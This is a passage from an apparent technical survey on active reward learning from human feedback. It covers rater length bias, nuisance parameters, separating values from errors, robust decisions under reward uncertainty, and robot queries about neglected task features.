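| Equal lengths | 62% | 62% | 88% | 88% | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| A shorter | 62% | 27% | 88% | 62% | 0.152 | 0.072 |

When A is longer, quality and length both favor it. The rater will probably pick A in all four cases, so we learn little from the choice. When A is shorter, quality still favors A but length favors the other response, and the chance of picking A ranges from 27% to 88% across the four cases. The most useful question is therefore one where what we think the rater values and the bias we suspect favor different responses.

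Both scores are higher for the question in which A is shorter, though the reward-only score is only slightly higher (0.072 bits against 0.067). If the rater picks the shorter A, the two scores rank the options for the next question differently. The reward-only score is now higher for a question with equal lengths (0.065 bits against 0.051), but the joint score is still higher for another question in which A is shorter (0.121 bits against 0.065).

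The better score depends on what the developer needs. If the only aim is to learn how much better A is than B, questions that compare answers of equal length avoid the length effect. But a developer who also has 100,000 old comparisons between answers of unequal length could use an estimate of the length effect to interpret them.

### When ignoring errors makes things worse

A learner that neglects the error model can end up further from the truth than it started. Suppose that in some field the better answer is always shorter, so A, the better answer, is shorter in every available comparison. The true quality gap is 2 and the true length effect is 1.5, so the rater picks A 62% of the time. The learner initially assigns a 50% probability to each quality gap and a 90% probability to length having no effect.

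A gap of 0.5 with no length effect also predicts 62%, and the learner initially gave that case nine times the probability of the true one. As answers accumulate, they rule out the other two cases, and the learner's probability for the wrong gap rises from 50% to about 90%, where it stays even with more answers of the same kind.

Sloman, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters*, call this negative interference. A nuisance parameter is an unknown quantity that affects the data but that the experimenter doesn't need for its own sake, like the length effect here. They prove that wrong starting beliefs about it can push the main estimate away from the truth, even if the model is correct. In extreme cases no finite amount of data is enough to correct this, and in their simulations milder versions were common.

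The remedy is to learn about the nuisance parameter too, which uses up questions that could have gone to the main quantity. In the example, this takes few questions. If someone rewrites a few pairs to make A longer, the two remaining cases predict 62% and 97%, so a handful of answers will usually separate them.

### A length effect is not yet a bias

Even if the answers establish that the length effect is 1.5, they can't show whether the rater mistakes length for quality or wants the extra detail. The learner could split each case that has a length effect into two, one for each kind of rater, but every question would score zero bits for distinguishing the two.

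The difference matters when the system has to choose an answer. With a quality gap of 0.5, the longer answer B is better by 1 point for the rater who wants detail, but the shorter answer A is better by 0.5 points for the rater who is misled. Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem implies that the developer needs a normative assumption to choose between these accounts. Several such assumptions are available, but any of them can fail.

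**Tasks with known payoffs.** The developer could include questions that have a right answer, such as a choice between a short correct proof and a long faulty one. If a rater keeps choosing the long faulty proofs, length is misleading them on these questions, and the developer assumes it misleads them elsewhere too. Horter and colleagues made a similar assumption when they tuned their formula for beta on questions with known answers.

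Known payoffs also let us separate beta from the size of the reward, which we can't do with ordinary comparisons. *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) shows that knowing the reward gap for a single pair is enough. If we know that one option is 2 points better and someone picks it 73% of the time, their beta is 0.5.

This assumption fails if people make different mistakes in the two settings. Someone who can't follow a proof may use its length as a clue to whether it is correct, yet judge travel advice well and prefer it to be long. The test would then lead the developer to discard a real preference.

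Judgements that people endorse on reflection can help a learner separate values from errors. If a rater prefers the longer of two answers, the developer could show them that it mostly repeats itself and ask whether they stand by their choice. If they withdraw it, the learner counts the effect of length as an error. Considered judgements are useful evidence because they may contain different mistakes from quick choices.

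The method can't detect a mistake that the rater still makes after reflection. For example, a rater who wrongly believes a citation supports a claim will give the same answer both times. The follow-up question may also push people towards the reply that seems expected, much as a one-sided argument swayed some of Slovic and Tversky's participants.

The learner could assume that the rater behaves near-optimally and favour whichever account makes the rater's choices look more successful. Shah and colleagues started one of their learners this way. But which account the learner favours depends on how we measure success. For example, suppose the quality gap is 0.5, the length effect is 1.5, and A is longer in half of the comparisons and shorter in the rest.

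| | Rater wants length | Length misleads rater |
|---|---|---|
| Picks the better answer | 81% | 57% |
| Average loss per choice | 0.25 points | 0.21 points |

The first row suggests that the rater wants length. The second suggests the opposite, because the misled rater makes more mistakes but loses only half a point on each. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes a standard points-based version of the assumption, in which a person's behaviour falls short of the best possible total by no more than a set amount. A limit of 0.23 points per choice would allow the account with the bias and rule out the other.

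If raters do not all share a bias, the learner could keep only what they have in common. For example, every rater might respond to accuracy but only some to length. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) proves that comparing raters can recover the shared factors, provided that each rater's reward is a weighted sum of hidden factors and the weights vary enough. Treating the shared factors as the raters' real values also requires assuming that every rater responds to everything that matters and that no irrelevant factor influences all of them.

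Ng and colleagues accept that a bias shared by every rater would look exactly like a value, and length bias may well be one. The method can also mistake a value for a bias. If half the raters care whether an answer is respectful to religious readers and the rest don't, the learner would discard that concern. The experiments by Ng and colleagues focus on a different version, in which someone names the suspect feature beforehand, so a person has to decide at the start that length is irrelevant.

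These assumptions are more useful together than alone. If a rater chooses long faulty proofs and also withdraws similar choices on reflection, the case for a bias is stronger, though both tests could rest on the same mistaken idea about what raters want. If the tests disagree, the developer at least knows that one of the assumptions is wrong.

### Acting while the reward is uncertain

A learner that can't identify the true reward function can still try to avoid the worst outcomes. Lazzati and Metelli start from the feasible set, which contains every reward function compatible with the feedback. For each possible decision, their robust rule finds the largest loss under any reward function in the set, then picks the decision for which that loss is smallest. Most existing methods instead pick one reward function from the set and act as though it were true.

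Suppose the learner must report how much better A is than B when A is longer. The true difference is 2 points if the rater wants length and 0.5 if length misleads them. The robust estimate is 1.25, because its error can't exceed 0.75. The true difference isn't 1.25 under either account, and Lazzati and Metelli point out that a robust estimate may lie outside the feasible set.

Now suppose that A is shorter and the system must show the user one answer. Showing A loses 1 point if the rater wanted length, and showing B loses 0.5 points if length was misleading. The robust rule therefore shows B, however unlikely the developer thinks the rater is to want length. A learner that used probabilities would show A whenever it put the chance that the rater wanted length below one in three.

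The worst possible loss also indicates whether the feedback is good enough for a particular use. If the loss is too large, Lazzati and Metelli recommend collecting more feedback or accepting a weaker guarantee. They turn the rule into an efficient algorithm for one use, judging how strongly someone prefers one policy to another. The rule still needs normative assumptions, because without them, the feasible set contains every reward function.

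### Robots that ask about what people neglected

Someone teaching a robot arm to carry coffee across a table may keep the cup upright every time but move it past a laptop at varying distances. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) models this by giving each feature of the task its own beta. The person's movements depend on beta multiplied by the feature's importance, so a beta near zero and an importance near zero look the same.

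The robot looks for features that vary a lot between demonstrations, since people who attend to a feature tend to keep it steady. It names the feature it is unsure about and asks for more demonstrations with that feature in mind. When it fits the reward function, it gives the new demonstrations a high beta for that feature and a low beta for the others.

Merker and colleagues tested this with 12 people, who guided a real robot arm after each of three kinds of request. The table shows how the new demonstrations changed the robot's performance, on a scale where 1 is the difference between the best and worst routes in the test set.

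| Request | Change in performance |
|---|---|
| Asked for more demonstrations, without guidance | −0.018 |
| Showed what it had learned, then asked | −0.016 |
| Named the neglected feature, then asked | +0.021 |

Most of the improvement came from how the robot interpreted the demonstrations. When the researchers gave every feature the same beta, demonstrations from the third group also made the robot worse, by 0.017. When they applied the special betas to all three groups, they no longer detected a difference between the groups. The explanation was still useful because it gave a reason to assume that people were attending to the named feature.

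The study did not test whether the robot can distinguish a feature that people neglect from one they don't care about. The researchers had told everyone to keep the cup away from the laptop and from people, and the robot always named a feature that had been neglected in the earlier demonstrations. The full method also uses a language model to identify which features a typical person would consider necessary, and ignores the rest. That is a normative assumption, and the robot might never ask someone about an unusual concern.

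*Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) replaced the extra demonstrations with adaptive comparisons. The robot keeps what it learned about the features people demonstrated well, discards what it learned about the neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have near-zero importance. It then scores questions by expected information gain, which favors questions about the neglected features. In simulations, this recovered 13% more reward than the standard method after five questions and 11% more after ten.

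In a new study with 12 people, the robot updated its estimates after every answer. Discarding the misleading lessons and telling people which feature to focus on each improved the learned reward, and each helped more when combined with the other. People also found the questions easier when they knew what to focus on.

Directing people's attention also has drawbacks. The learner assumes that someone who focuses on the distance to a person ignores everything else, so it cannot learn from their answers how they weigh that distance against keeping the cup level. In simulations with one neglected feature, performance with explanations rose at first and then declined. One participant was unsure how much priority to give the named feature, and another preferred to balance the features without guidance. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the focus as the robot learns, but have not tested when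 to do so.

### Choosing whom to ask

A learner with several raters can also choose which one to ask. *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers* (2023) studies this choice when the questions are random and the learner already knows each rater's beta. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) studies choosing the question and the rater together, and lets each rater's beta depend on the question's subject, but it also assumes the betas are known.

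Freedman and colleagues simulated a system that recommends conferences to a student and queries professors about which kinds of paper are most relevant. Applied papers were worth 8 points and benchmark papers 5. The system had to estimate the size of this difference, because if applied papers were worth only 6 points, a different conference would be best.

The most reliable professor's answers can't show whether the difference is 3 points or 1, because a professor with a beta of 50 practically always prefers applied papers in both cases. Freedman and colleagues note that the system could learn more from a professor with a beta of 0.01, who makes more mistakes when the difference is small. That is true in principle, but telling the two cases apart reliably would take about 100,000 answers, because this professor would pick applied papers 50.75% of the time if the difference were 3 points and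 50.25% if it were 1. With a beta of 0.5, the rates would be 82% and 62%, and about 50 answers would be enough.

On 20 simulated versions of the task, the system that chose when to ask and whom to ask earned more reward than systems that asked for a fixed period and then stopped. It also did better than a version that chose when to ask but asked a professor chosen at random.

All the simulated professors have the same values, so any disagreement counts as error. Among real raters, someone with unusual values might look unreliable, and the system would then stop asking them. Freedman and colleagues warn that reliability estimates could also reflect differences in education or cultural background, and suggest auditing the estimates and setting rules for how often the system consults each group.

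### How close anyone has come to the full task

A complete system would keep a joint posterior over values and errors, use it to choose each question, and run live with people who judge by their own values. No published system appears to do all of this. The second study by Merker and colleagues comes closest, because its questions adapted to real people's answers and its model allowed for inattention. But the researchers told the robot which features people had neglected and told participants what to value.

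Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimate values and errors together in language models rather than people. The values cover a model's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. The errors include short-sightedness, a habit of repeating the last action and occasional lapses. Estimating both together predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning. Kim and colleagues did something similar with people in their road-crossing and driving games. Neither study used adaptive questions.

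The calculation is manageable for small problems. With 100 reward functions and 20 error models, the learner must update 2,000 pairs after each answer. For a reward model with billions of parameters, it would need approximations, and Freedman and colleagues call this a significant engineering challenge.

### Problems with real people

Raters get tired and careless in long sessions, and an adaptive system can mistake this for a bias. Suppose it starts with ordinary pairs and later turns to pairs that set quality against length. If the rater picks the better answer less often in the second half, the cause may be length or tiredness. To tell which, the system can repeat some early questions at random points in the second half. If the answers to those have also become less reliable, beta, the rater's consistency, has probably fallen.

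Choosing questions by a good score also avoids some tiring ones. *Learning Reward Functions from Diverse Sources of Human Feedback* (2020) explains that information gain favours questions that the person finds easy but whose answers the learner can't predict. A question is worth 0.71 bits if two equally likely reward functions each predict a different answer with 95% confidence, and nothing if both predict an even split. Information gain is less effective at avoiding tiring questions when the learner is measuring a quantity such as a discount rate, because the best questions are then close choices.

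People's preferences may change during the questions as they work out what they think. *On the Pros and Cons of Active Learning for Moral Preference Elicitation* (Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues, 2024) simulated this for decisions about which of two patients should receive a kidney. Partway through, the simulated people simplified their decision rule, made it more complex or replaced it. With few patient features to consider, a Bayesian adaptive method recovered quickly and overtook random questions. With many features and a drastic change, adaptive questions did no better than random ones and sometimes did worse, because the system had chosen them using answers that no longer applied.

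A learner can reduce the damage by giving older answers less weight and mixing in random questions. It can also test whether the questions caused the change by asking different people the same questions in different orders. But the developer still has to decide which preference to use. Someone who stops favouring younger patients after 20 comparisons may have thought the matter through, or may have adopted a simple rule to finish the task.

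**Strategic answers.** Ray found little sign that participants gamed adaptive questions about gambles, but they could gain only a few cents by doing so. Raters who shape a widely used AI system have more to gain. Suppose raters prefer longer answers by 0.5 points on average and pick them 62% of the time. If one rater in ten starts always picking the longer answer, the rate rises to 66% and the estimated preference rises to 0.66 points.

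People may also exaggerate to be helpful. Freedman and colleagues note that when a person and an AI system work towards the person's goals, the person's best behaviour often includes teaching the system. The joint posterior can include an error model for people who exaggerate, and the developer can assign questions in a way that raters can't control. However, a rater who learns that the system discounts choices that look biased has a new reason to disguise them.

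Biases measured with gambles may not carry over to judging AI outputs. For example, someone who overweights small chances in a lottery may not do so when reading medical advice. Abels and colleagues found that language models' preferences, estimated from 15 standard tests, many of them from behavioural economics, did not consistently predict what the models did in games where several goals conflicted. Fitting a model of behaviour to one game helped somewhat in predicting behaviour in another. People may differ from language models, but the same comparison would be worth making with human raters.

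The safest approach is to measure errors in the task where the learner will use the estimates, as Yang and colleagues did with lawyers. A developer could do the same with ordinary chatbot answers, mix in a few questions with known answers, and test the fitted error model on comparisons it has not seen. Laboratory results on gambles would still help in choosing candidate error models.
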